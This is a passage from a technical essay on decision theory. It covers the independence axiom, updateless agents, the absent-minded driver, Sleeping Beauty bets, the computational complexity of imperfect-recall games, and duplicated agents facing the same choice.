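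For bets that multiply wealth, this advice amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. For bets that add or subtract fixed sums, ergodicity economics recommends maximising expected wealth. The post infers that the agent's utility function changes with her circumstances, which violates independence.

Several commenters doubted this. Someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth also stakes a quarter, and she satisfies independence. When the bets change, her policy changes but her utility function doesn't. The author answered that the two agents differ over fixed sums, where the logarithmic one is still risk-averse and the ergodic one is risk-neutral. A commenter replied that if the sums are small compared with the agent's wealth, the logarithm is almost a straight line and the two hardly differ. If the sums are large, ignoring risk can ruin the ergodic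 agent, and then her wealth doesn't grow at all.

The author also described a reversal in which two options share a component, and the agent's preference between the remaining parts depends on whether the shared component multiplies wealth or adds to it. This would violate independence if she ranked only lotteries over final wealth. But he says that she ranks final wealth together with the process that produced it. He allows that her preferences would satisfy the axiom if the process counted as part of the outcome, though he considers that move trivial. This is the same dispute as the one over Maya's disappointment, and the reversal doesn't show that someone who cares only about the money may violate the axiom.

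Another commenter pointed out that the example doesn't support giving up separability either. To support that, the author would need a case where the agent would abandon her plan if she reconsidered halfway but does better by sticking to it. An agent who satisfies independence also sticks to her plan. Maya remains the clearer example, because her preferences violate independence even though they concern only prizes and probabilities.

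### What one choice can reveal

Nesov's point can be made precise. Suppose an agent chooses one lottery, L, from a finite menu, where policies that yield the same lottery count as one option. Then some utility function makes L strictly best if and only if L is not a mixture of the other options.

To prove this, suppose first that L is a mixture of other options. For any utility function, L's expected utility is then a weighted average of theirs. An average can't be higher than all the numbers in it, so one of those options is at least as good as L.

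Now suppose that L is not such a mixture. A lottery over *n* outcomes is a list of *n* probabilities, so we can treat it as a point in *n*-dimensional space. The mixtures of the other options form a closed convex set, and L lies outside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface divides L from that set. This means that there are numbers u₁, …, uₙ such that

u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ

is greater for L's probabilities than for those of any lottery in the set. If we take these numbers as the utilities of the outcomes, the sum is expected utility, and L is strictly best.

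So when the resolute Maya chooses D from the dealer's tree, her choice reveals nothing irregular. D isn't a mixture of the other lotteries she could have chosen, and anyone who values $1 million at less than 10/11 of the value of $5 million would rank D above C.

A choice can conflict with expected utility only if it lies among the mixtures of the alternatives. The second Anna's choice did, because she liked a mixed policy best. Even then, someone who only saw her choose it couldn't rule out that she was indifferent. To rule that out, they would have to see her pay a cent for it and know that she prefers more money to less.

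A single policy can also contain both of Allais's choices. Suppose a fair coin determines whether Maya will choose between A and B or between C and D, and she settles both answers before the toss. Using the same weights and utilities as before, Buchak's formula gives these values:

| After heads, after tails | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
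| A, C | 44.5% | 55.5% | 0% | 0.380 |
| A, D (or B, C) | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.378 |
| B, D | 45.5% | 44.5% | 10% | 0.377 |

The middle lottery is an even mixture of the other two. An expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer it, and Maya doesn't either. If she chooses her whole policy at once, she plans to take A and C, although she would take D if she had to choose only between C and D.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. When the function *r* curves upwards, as Maya's does, a mixture is never worth more than its best component. So if Maya strictly prefers one policy in a single problem, some utility function also ranks that policy first. But no single utility function fits both this plan and her choice of D over C.

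Nesov's claim is therefore almost right. A single policy choice is compatible with expected utility unless the agent strictly prefers a mixture to each of the options in it, like the mother who would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child. A stronger coherence requirement has to come from comparing the agent's choices across different problems.

### Menus the agent might have faced

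We could ask what Maya would have chosen from other menus. Her Allais preferences violate independence even if she never faces both pairs.

Nesov anticipated this reply. He thinks it amounts to asking what an updateless agent would do if someone suddenly prohibited most of her policies after she had settled her preferences but before she chose, and she updated on the prohibition. That doesn't happen to her. If she had thought a prohibition possible, her original policy would already have covered it, just as Maya's covered both results of the coin.

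Fallenstein (2012) had raised the same worry in *Why you must maximize expected utility*. She observed that a perfect reasoner could write a giant table saying what to do in every conceivable situation, and would then face only a single choice between tables. She therefore questioned the point of asking what such a reasoner would choose from a different set of tables.

She answers that people can't survey all their future options, so they need general principles. She imagines someone with a perfectly rational AI, which she calls a genie. This person must give the genie a formula for choosing the best table from whatever set turns out to be possible. The formula has to cover many possible sets, even if the genie uses it only once.

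We can reasonably require this formula to rank the options the same way in every menu. Fallenstein imagines two AIs with identical preferences, one controlling the stock markets and the other controlling the world's nuclear weapons. If each AI's preferences depended on what it could have done, the two would come into conflict despite having the same program. She concludes that a direction for steering the world shouldn't depend on who is steering. But Maya's ranking already meets this requirement, because she ranks A above B and D above C whatever else is on offer.

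Fallenstein needs a further argument for independence. Suppose Omega invites you to bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it cancels the game and probably sends you a book. Heads is the better bet if Omega is still there, and your bet makes no difference if it has gone, so you should bet on heads.

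Fallenstein specifies two conditions for this reasoning. The choice of act must not change the probability of the event (here, Omega's absence), and if the event happens, both acts must lead to the same distribution over outcomes. Counterfactual mugging violates the second condition because Anna's policy determines whether she gets $10,000 after heads. Fallenstein's argument therefore doesn't imply that Anna should refuse Omega. The argument also concerns someone who chooses complete plans, which makes it a promising counterexample to Garrabrant's first premise.

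Maya can still resist Fallenstein's argument. If she knew that the winning ticket was among the first eleven, she would prefer the million to G. If she knew that it wasn't, she wouldn't care. Fallenstein would infer that she should prefer C to D, but Maya denies that her preference after learning something settles her preference before she learns it.

Fallenstein supports the inference by comparing it with a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, you should already think the hypothesis more likely than you do. The rule holds because a hypothesis's present probability is an average of the probabilities it would have after each result. The comparison works only if the value of an act is also an average of this kind, which is the point in dispute.

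*On The Independence Axiom* accepts that independence is almost trivially true for the genie and objects only that real agents live in time and can't choose from outside it. This concedes too much, because a genie could survey every table at once and still rank them by Buchak's formula.

Fallenstein considers a case like that of the mother with one treat: a parent has one old car to give to one of two children. She gives the same answer as Gustafsson but adds a test. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, the parent could ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved, and thought either answer equally likely. Most parents would still prefer the coin, so the 50% chance can't be all they care about. She thinks it is a mistake to want the world to move towards a probability distribution, because probabilities of this kind aren't features of the world.

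*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) takes the opposing view seriously. Its argument depends on whether an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help define her ends, or whether prospects matter to her only because of the outcomes they may lead to. If Maya's attitude to risk is part of what she wants, her behaviour in the dealer's tree doesn't show that she is pursuing her ends badly. Fallenstein and Maya therefore disagree about what can be an end, and a theory about choosing whole plans doesn't resolve that disagreement.

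### The complete class theorem

In an earlier post, *Complete Class* (2018), Demski tried to defend expected utility without hypothetical bets. He thought an agent that cares about consequences has no reason to fit its decisions to bets it will never face. The complete class theorem involves only the options the agent has, so it could in principle apply to an agent that chooses just once.

Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two states the world is in, and has three options. The first number in each pair is the utility it gets in state 1, and the second is the utility it gets in state 2:

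(4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1)

An option is admissible if no other option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. As things stand, all three options are admissible, but no expected-utility maximiser would choose (1, 1). If state 1 has probability *p*, the first two options are worth 4*p* and 4(1 − *p*). At least one of these is always 2 or more, while (1, 1) is worth 1.

The theorem removes (1, 1) by allowing the agent to randomise. If it tosses a fair coin between the first two options, it has an expected utility of 2 in both states, which beats 1 in both. In general, when there are finitely many states and acts, every option that remains admissible after randomising maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The proof uses a separating hyperplane again. In the one-choice result, the probabilities were given and the hyperplane supplied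 the utilities. Here the utilities are given and it supplies the probabilities. (A commenter noticed that some of these may be zero. Someone who always gives heads a probability of zero may have an admissible policy, because no other policy scores better if the coin always lands tails.)

The coin beats (1, 1) only because we valued an even chance of 4 or 0 at 2, which already assumes that utility is linear in probability. On Buchak's theory, the coin is worth 4 × r(1/2). With Maya's weights this is 1.5, so she would also toss the coin. But if r(p) = p³, the coin is worth only 0.5, so the agent keeps (1, 1), and the theorem gives them no reason to change.

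Demski saw that the argument relied on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms at this point, and he sketched a way to avoid assuming independence. He proposed making the coin part of the world, so that each state splits in two according to how the coin lands. He expected independence to then follow from admissibility.

Splitting the states still leaves both options admissible. In the four new states, the randomised option pays 4, 0, 0 and 4, while (1, 1) pays 1 in each, so neither is at least as good as the other in every state. The same is true of the Allais choices if we treat each ticket as a state. B is better than A on ten tickets and worse on one, and D is better than C on the same ten and worse on the same one, so admissibility allows Maya to choose A and D.

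To rule out her preferences, we would have to compare options on the first eleven tickets as a group, using what she would prefer if she knew the winner was among them. That reintroduces the assumption of separability. The theorem Demski wanted to use for the rest of his sketch is also about separable preferences.

Another commenter made a more general criticism. The theorem shows that we can describe an admissible choice afterwards as maximising some weighted sum, not that the agent chose it that way. For example, some utility function fits each policy Maya prefers, but she doesn't use any of these functions to choose.

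### Agents that keep their own decision rule

Garrabrant's second premise is that reflectively stable agents are updateless. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an April 2026 post, uses reflective stability to argue for expected utility instead. It considers a leader who must appoint a successor before either of them knows which options the successor will face. The leader is reflectively stable if her appointment always leads to the same results as appointing someone who would choose as she would.

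Suppose Maya is retiring. In one case, a fair coin will decide which choice her successor faces, A or B, or C or D. One candidate for the job would choose A and D, as Maya would if she faced each pair alone. The other would choose A and C. In a second case, the successor will choose between A and B if the coin lands heads, and will automatically get C if it lands tails. One candidate would choose B, and the other would choose A, as Maya would.

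An even chance of B or C has the same odds as an even chance of A or D, so Maya chooses between the same two lotteries in both cases. Stability requires her to appoint the candidate who takes A and D in the first case, and the one who takes A in the second, so she must pick a different lottery each time. But the post also assumes that an agent's choice depends only on the list of lotteries available, which it calls consequentialism. Maya can't satisfy both conditions, and the post argues that only expected-utility maximisers can satisfy them in every such setup.

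This doesn't refute Garrabrant, because the updateless Maya rejects the assumption that her successor's choice should depend only on what is available after the toss. She chooses the best policy for the whole problem, which in the first case is to take A and C, and appoints the candidate who will carry it out. He does what she would do if she stayed. She counts as unstable only because the theorem compares him with the Maya who faces C and D alone. Like Hammond's theorem, the theorem shows what follows for someone who already accepts separability.

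Demski and colleagues prove that an agent who chooses whole policies never strictly prefers one that involves modifying itself, provided that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. This is because, for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore equally good.

The paper assumes expected utility throughout, but this proof hardly uses it. The proof requires only that the agent rank policies with the same outward behaviour equally. Maya's ranking also satisfies this if the same behaviour always yields the same lottery. An agent can therefore be reflectively stable while violating independence, as Garrabrant's conclusion requires. However, the theorem shows that updateless agents are stable under this assumption, which doesn't establish his second premise, that stable agents are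 updateless.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for a reason close to Nesov's. A single maximisation fixes the whole policy, so there aren't really two decision points where the agent at one could trust the agent at the other. They also think this is unrealistic, because even a powerful agent couldn't work out its entire policy in advance and would have to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

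They therefore turn to Dai's 2009 version, which chooses each act separately. This means that proving stability takes stronger assumptions. In one theorem, they assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its acts also looks at least as good when considered alone. They admit this practically assumes that the agent trusts its own decisions.

Another theorem replaces that assumption with several others. The agent must know that it will follow the same rule at other decision points, and it must not underestimate how well the rule will do there. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Once an agent makes more than one decision, it again matters whether its decisions are coherent with each other.

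Nesov had already told Garrabrant in 2022 that each view was incomplete, because expected utility relies on an unjustified assumption about updating and updatelessness has no account of coherence. In 2025, Nesov still thought that expected utility has no foundation for an agent who makes a single updateless decision. But he found it natural that one agent's acts should express some consistent preference, even if it doesn't take the form of expected utility. One decision directs all the acts of an updateless agent, but if an agent updates, something else has to unite its acts. He suggested that this could be a shared identity that is the source of the preference but doesn't make a single decision covering every act.

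Maya and Tom are a modest example of what he may have in mind. Neither can decide for the other, but we can still ask whether their answers to the dealer fit the ranking they share.

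## An agent that cannot tell its decision points apart

Maya and Tom each know which of them is answering the dealer, but someone with a poor memory may not know which of her own decisions she is making. In that case, it can be unclear whether she makes one decision or several, even if she has one ranking, one account and one plan.

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The two exits form an information set, a group of decision points that he can't tell apart, so any plan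 he makes has to treat them alike.

If he plans to leave at an exit, he gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1, so he plans to continue. When he comes to an exit, he reasons that this plan takes him past both exits, so he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. He wants to drop his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew all along that he would reach an exit. But if the same reasoning would have made him leave at the first exit, he can't be at the second, so he should continue after all.

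### Tossing a coin at each exit

The driver can do better if he randomises. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit, drawing afresh each time. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, and he ends up at the motel if he continues twice. The plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to everything in it. The driver doesn't violate independence by preferring to randomise, because his plan isn't a mixture of the two definite plans, always leaving and always continuing. Neither of those gets him home, so tossing a single coin in the bar to choose between them wouldn't either. Drawing afresh at each exit gets him home 2/9 of the time. J. R. Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising at the decision points can beat every definite plan only if the agent may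 pass through the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein call this possibility absentmindedness.

### Reconsidering the plan on the road

Suppose the driver sets out with *p* = 2/3. In three trips, he reaches the first exit three times and the second twice, on average. When he finds himself at an exit, it seems natural for him to assign credence 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. These credences are self-locating because they concern where he is, not what the highway is like.

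He now considers switching to a new probability *q*, and he takes himself to be setting it for both exits. By his present credences, the switch is worth

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

If he is at the first exit, the whole trip is still ahead of him. If he is at the second, he gets 1 with probability *q* and 4 otherwise. His expected payoff across the two cases is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he stays with 2/3, so he switches. But a driver who used 1/3 from the start would average only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, less than the 4/3 he would average with 2/3.

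The calculation applies *q* to the later exit but not the earlier one. If the driver is at the second exit, he got there by continuing at the first, and the calculation uses a probability of 2/3 for that. But the reasoning that makes him switch now would also have made him switch at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein note that in Leonard Savage's version of standard theory, the possible states of the world are independent of the agent's act. "I am at the second exit" isn't such a state, because it depends on what the driver does at exits.

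A driver who continues with probability *p* assigns credence 1/(1 + *p*) to being at the first exit, and would then do best to switch his probability of continuing to (4 − 3*p*)/6. The only plan he would keep under this kind of review is *p* = 4/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19, less than that of the best plan.

With perfect memory, the two would coincide. The earlier proof that an updating agent follows the best policy doesn't apply to the driver, because it assumed only one choice in each history. The driver can make two choices on one trip, each after the same observation, so the plan's value includes a *p*² term.

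His estimate of the trip's value also rises on the way. In the bar he valued it at 4/3, but at an exit he values it at 1.6, although he was certain to reach one. The estimate rises because he makes it twice on the trips that get past the first exit, and those are the better trips. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry observe that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information. Bayesian updating cannot explain such a change, because the driver has learnt nothing to update on.

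### Controlling one exit at a time

The game theorists Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver can determine only what he does at the exit where he is. The same reasoning applies at the other exit, and he knows this, but he has to treat his behaviour there as given. If he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his options are worth:

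| Act now | At the first exit (credence 3/5) | At the second exit (credence 2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. At any other *p*, one act is strictly better, so 2/3 is the only stable plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also reach this result, crediting discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They prove that an optimal plan always passes the test.

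The answer depends on the driver's credence of 3/5 that he is at the first exit. Some people prefer to divide the probability of each complete trip equally between the exits it passes. The driver leaves at the first exit on 1/3 of his trips and reaches both exits on the other 2/3, so this method gives a credence of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, while leaving is worth only 4/3. He would therefore abandon his best plan and continue for certain.

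Piccione and Rubinstein weren't persuaded that this was the only way to see the problem. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead someone to think that changing his act now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances. They also describe a driver who can control what he does at the later exit. At each exit he runs a computer program that recommends the best plan. He can accept the recommendation, or replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If he believes he accepted the recommendation at any earlier exit, he will sometimes do better, by his own calculations, to replace the program.

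With a replacement probability of 1/3, the sums are the same as above, 1.8 against 1.6. But someone who erases the program whenever he has the option will erase it at the first exit, which makes his trips worth 1. He can expect 1.8 only if he thinks he would have answered the same question differently at the other exit. The example shows that a driver may have more control than Aumann and his co-authors allow, but it doesn't make switching a good policy.

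### One driver as a team

If the driver treats his behaviour at the other exit as given, he reasons like a member of a team. Isbell had suggested this reading of imperfect memory. On this reading, the driver's plan is like the simple instructions an organisation gives its many agents because they have the same interests but act at different times and can't communicate well.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to arrive first and each taking the other's behaviour as fixed. If both follow the same instruction, they settle on continuing with probability 2/3. But there is another stable arrangement, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. They get home whenever the one who continues arrives first, so the average payoff is 2, more than the driver can get from any plan available to him. He can't use this arrangement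 because he can't tell which agent he is. Gilboa's model therefore represents the driver being a single agent as a requirement that both agents behave alike.

Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would think of the drive as involving two selves, each taking the other's choice as given. They also point out that a team may be able to pass on an order but not the information behind it. An officer in the field may be able to tell the artillery to fire without being able to describe the enemy's position. Likewise, a forgetful person could remember a conclusion but forget the reasons for it. So whether he should treat his other decisions as fixed depends partly on what he can remember from one decision to the next.

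### Causal and evidential stability

The dispute over what the driver controls resembles the one between causal and evidential decision theory. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define two kinds of stable policy, which they call equilibria. Each combines a decision theory with a rule for self-locating credence:

- Causal decision theory with generalized thirding: the agent's credence for being at a decision point is proportional to the probability that her policy takes her there. If she changes her act now, her acts at all other decision points stay the same.
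- Evidential decision theory with generalized double halving: her credence in each complete history that passes through the present information set is proportional to its original probability, however often it does so. If she changes her act now, she makes the same change every time she is in this information set.

A policy is a causal or evidential equilibrium if the agent never gains, by the corresponding way of reckoning, from changing what she does at an information set she might reach. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver is in a causal equilibrium at *p* = 2/3. A driver who reasons evidentially is certain to reach an exit, so reaching one doesn't change the probabilities he assigns to the three possible trips. He therefore values any *p* at 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest at 2/3, so he stays there too.

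The driver example shows why the causal rule fits with thirding. At an exit, continuing is worth (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*) and leaving is worth 4*p*/(1 + *p*). The difference, multiplied by the average number of exits he visits, 1 + *p*, is 4 − 6*p*, which is the slope of the plan's value, V(*p*). Tewolde and colleagues prove in general that an act's causal value times the expected number of visits equals the slope of the policy's value in the direction of that act. The causal equilibria are therefore exactly the policies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order test for a maximum under constraints. Evidential equilibria are the policies that can't be improved by any change, however large, to the probabilities at a single information set.

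In a 2022 working paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that every ex ante optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and that every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. ("De se" choice is choice from the standpoint of someone who asks where she is now.) The first claim holds because if no change of policy is an improvement, then no change at a single information set is. The second holds because if no change at a single information set is an improvement, then no small change there is either. Every such problem has an optimal policy, so it has equilibria of both kinds.

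A stable policy isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose Nora chooses X or Y on Monday and again on Tuesday, without knowing either time which day it is. She earns 3 if she picks X both times, 2 if she picks Y both times and nothing otherwise. If she picks X with probability *x* each time, her policy has an expected payoff of 3*x*² + 2(1 − *x*)².

| Nora's policy | Value | Causal equilibrium | Evidential equilibrium |
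|---|---|---|---|
| always X | 3 | yes | yes |
| always Y | 2 | yes | no |
| X with probability 2/5 | 1.2 | yes | no |

If Nora always picks Y, a causal theorist tells her to pick it again, because picking X on only one day would leave her with nothing. With the randomised policy, either act is worth 1.2 (2/5 × 3 or 3/5 × 2), so she has no reason to change, even though this value of *x* gives her the lowest expected payoff. An evidential theorist assumes that if she picks X now, she also picks it on the other day, and so recommends always picking X, which is the best policy.

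She is sure to find it only because the two choices belong to one information set. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider someone who knows which of two choices she is making but, at the later one, has forgotten what she did at the earlier one. She earns 2 if she goes right both times, 1 if she goes left both times, and less than 1 if her choices don't match. On either theory, going left is best at each choice if she expects to go left at the other, as with Anna's matching requests for $10 or $20. This remains true however large the prize for going right twice is.

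Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example and contrast it with perfect recall, where a plan is optimal if the agent cannot improve it by changing her act at just one of the points she reaches. An expected-utility maximiser with perfect recall can therefore check her plan one decision at a time. If she forgets, she has to compare whole policies, as an updateless agent does.

### Betting on tails

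The credence rules take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give heads when she wakes. Thirders say 1/3, because a third of such wakings follow heads. Halvers say 1/2, because she already knew she would wake and so has learnt nothing about the coin.

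Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys at price *c*, she loses *c* on heads and gains 2(1 − *c*) on tails. The policy is worth

½ × (−c) + ½ × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 3c/2

so she should buy at any price below 2/3. Whether she does depends on both her credence and her decision theory. A causal Beauty counts the one ticket in front of her, and an evidential Beauty reasons that if the coin landed tails she buys two. The highest price each would pay is:

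| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding: tails has probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Halving: tails has probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Both combinations that Tewolde and colleagues study give the right price, so the bets don't settle which credence is correct. The other two don't, because an evidential thirder counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in the number of tickets, and a causal halver doesn't count it at all. The right price depends on how the seller pays out. If only the ticket from the first waking counted, Beauty should pay no more than 1/2, whatever she believes about the coin.

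Piccione and Rubinstein used a bet of this kind against beliefs like a halver's. At each waking, Beauty can accept a deal that gains her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. A causal halver accepts every time, so she gains $1.10 on heads and loses $2 on tails. This is a bad gamble, but she still wins on heads. A bookmaker can guarantee that she loses by also selling her a bet before she goes to sleep, which she then thinks fair, that costs her $1.50 on heads and pays $1.50 on tails. Together, the bets lose her $0.40 on heads and $0.50 on tails. The evidential halver avoids this loss by turning down the deal at each waking, because she calculates that accepting would cost her $2 in total on tails.

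Conitzer argued in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) that this escape fails in a variant of the problem, and that evidential thirders are no better off there. An example with coloured rooms shows why most easily. On tails, Beauty wakes once in a red room and once in a blue one. On heads, she wakes only once, and a second coin determines the colour.

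Suppose she sees red. She had a 1/2 chance of tails, which guarantees a red waking, and a 1/4 chance of heads and waking in the red room. Both credence rules now give tails a probability of 2/3, since she can wake in the red room only once. If she also thinks that buying a ticket here is evidence that she buys one in the blue room, she will pay up to $0.80 for a ticket. At $0.75 a ticket, she loses $0.75 on heads, when she buys one, and gains $0.50 on tails, when she buys two. An even bet of $0.60 on heads, taken before she falls asleep, leaves her $0.15 poorer overall on heads and $0.10 poorer on tails.

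The argument requires Beauty's choice to be evidence of what she does in a symmetric situation where she has different information. The definition of an evidential equilibrium rules this out because a change of act affects only the present information set, and with that restriction Beauty stops at 2/3. But it isn't obvious that an evidential theorist can adopt the restriction. If one twin's cooperation is evidence of the other's, Beauty's choice in the red room should be evidence of what she would do in the blue one. She can avoid the loss by evaluating the whole policy before she goes to sleep, but then the credence she has in the red room doesn't affect what she does.

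### Recovering the best policy with a predictor

Oesterheld and Conitzer's result covers agents whose choices are linked because they face the same information set more than once, and it requires that they can randomise. If the driver cannot randomise, he has no causally stable plan, because leaving looks better if he always continues and continuing looks better if he always leaves.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors using the idea that you may be a simulation. They consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is 75% accurate. We can imagine that he tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the opaque box at random, and if it lands tails, he runs a simulation of you. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one chooser on heads and two on tails. Thirders would say you have a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, and halfers would say 1/4.

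The difference matters if we raise the sum in the small box. A policy of taking one box raises the chance of the million by 50 percentage points, so it is best if the small box holds less than $500,000. A causal thirder compares 1/3 × $1,000,000 with 2/3 of the small sum and gets the same limit. A causal halver compares 1/4 × $1,000,000 with 3/4 of the small sum, so he starts taking both boxes when that sum reaches about $333,000.

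Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method extends. Let F(*p*) be the probability that the other party performs an act when the agent performs it with probability *p*. If F is a polynomial of a suitable kind, some set of simulations reproduces it exactly. If F is merely continuous, a sequence of simulation models can approximate it as closely as we like, and those models have causally stable policies that approach the optimal ones. If F is differentiable, simulations that match its slope at the agent's actual policy are enough to make the optimal policies stable. For differentiable cases, Cooper and colleagues also give a direct rule for self-locating credence, generalised generalised thirding, which doesn't involve simulations.

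Another version of Dorothea's dilemma with Theodora needs the later methods. Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, so if she would otherwise cooperate with probability *p*, she now cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. Theodora has the same probability of cooperating on both awakenings, so she must cooperate on each with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). This function of *p* is differentiable but isn't a polynomial.

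The proofs assume that, given everyone's policy, the other parties' acts at different times are independent of each other. Cooper and colleagues show that the result can fail without this assumption.

### How hard the best policy is to find

If an agent has perfect recall, a computer can find her best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Forgetting makes the problem much harder. Tewolde and colleagues show this in their 2023 paper by starting from a problem in logic, which is to determine whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause involves three variables. They turn this into a decision for a forgetful agent. Chance picks one clause, and someone asks the agent, one variable at a time, whether each of its variables is true. She has forgotten which clause it was and what she has already answered,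 so her answer about a given variable cannot depend on the clause. She earns 1 if her answers satisfy the clause. She has a policy that guarantees 1 if and only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses. Finding her best policy would therefore solve the logical problem, which is NP-complete and for which no fast general method is known.

Stable policies can be easier to find. The 2023 and 2024 papers together give this picture for a single agent:

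| Task | Very fine precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| decide whether some policy reaches a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| find an evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| find a causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that a computer can solve by repeatedly making small improvements until no more are possible, which may take a very long time. Computer scientists believe CLS is the smaller class. The results for evidential equilibria assume a fixed limit on the number of acts at each information set. Without that limit, no polynomial-time method can find these equilibria even to moderate precision, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe are distinct turn out to be the same.

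The gap widens when the forgetful agent has an opponent. In the 2024 paper, a footballer taking a penalty picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way, and if she tosses a coin each time, she would do better to pick one side and stick to it. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, that is, no pair of policies that are best responses to each other. Evidential equilibria can also fail to exist in games with several players, and on standard assumptions, deciding whether one exists is harder than any problem in NP. Causal equilibria always exist, and finding one is about as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium between players with good memories.

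Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Such an agent can find a causal equilibrium, but partly because the conditions for one are so weak that Nora's worst policy meets them.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built 61 problems of three types to test methods for finding causal equilibria. In one type, an AI system can't tell whether it is acting in the real world or in a simulated test. In another, an agent must identify members of a subgroup while privacy constraints limit what it may remember. The third consists of randomly generated decision trees. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems.

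The researchers then compared gradient methods, which move the policy step by step in the direction where its value rises fastest, with regret matching, a family of methods known from computer poker. For each act, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better or worse that act would have done than the current policy. It then chooses acts with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. If the driver starts by continuing with probability 1/2, the simplest version of the method changes that probability to 1, then to 0.25, 0.73 and 0.66, and it soon settles at 2/3.

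In the tests, regret matching was consistently faster than the gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and it found policies that were at least as good and often better. The authors had not expected either result, because regret matching had worked well mainly in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and this kind of optimisation is harder. But it still searches only for causal equilibria. If Nora started by picking X with a probability below 2/5, regret matching would lead her to pick Y every time.

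## Duplicates who face the same choice

Nora made her two choices on different days, but a duplicated person and her copy can exist at the same time, and neither may know which one she is. Wei Dai (2009), in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, argued that the independence axiom makes no sense for this kind of uncertainty. The usual rationale for the axiom is that nobody receives more than one of a lottery's prizes. But the original and the copy each receive something, so the value of one prize can depend on the other, as the value of a left shoe depends on having the right one.

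### Two copies and two vaccines

In Dai's example, researchers copy Irene in her sleep. She and her copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Both women want at least one of them to have an effective vaccine. They think alike and have the same information, so they will press the same button. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and A and B are equally likely to be the one that does.

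| Button | If vaccine A works | If vaccine B works | Chance of protecting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | protects both | protects neither | 1/2 |
| B | protects neither | protects both | 1/2 |
| C | protects the original | protects the copy | 1 |

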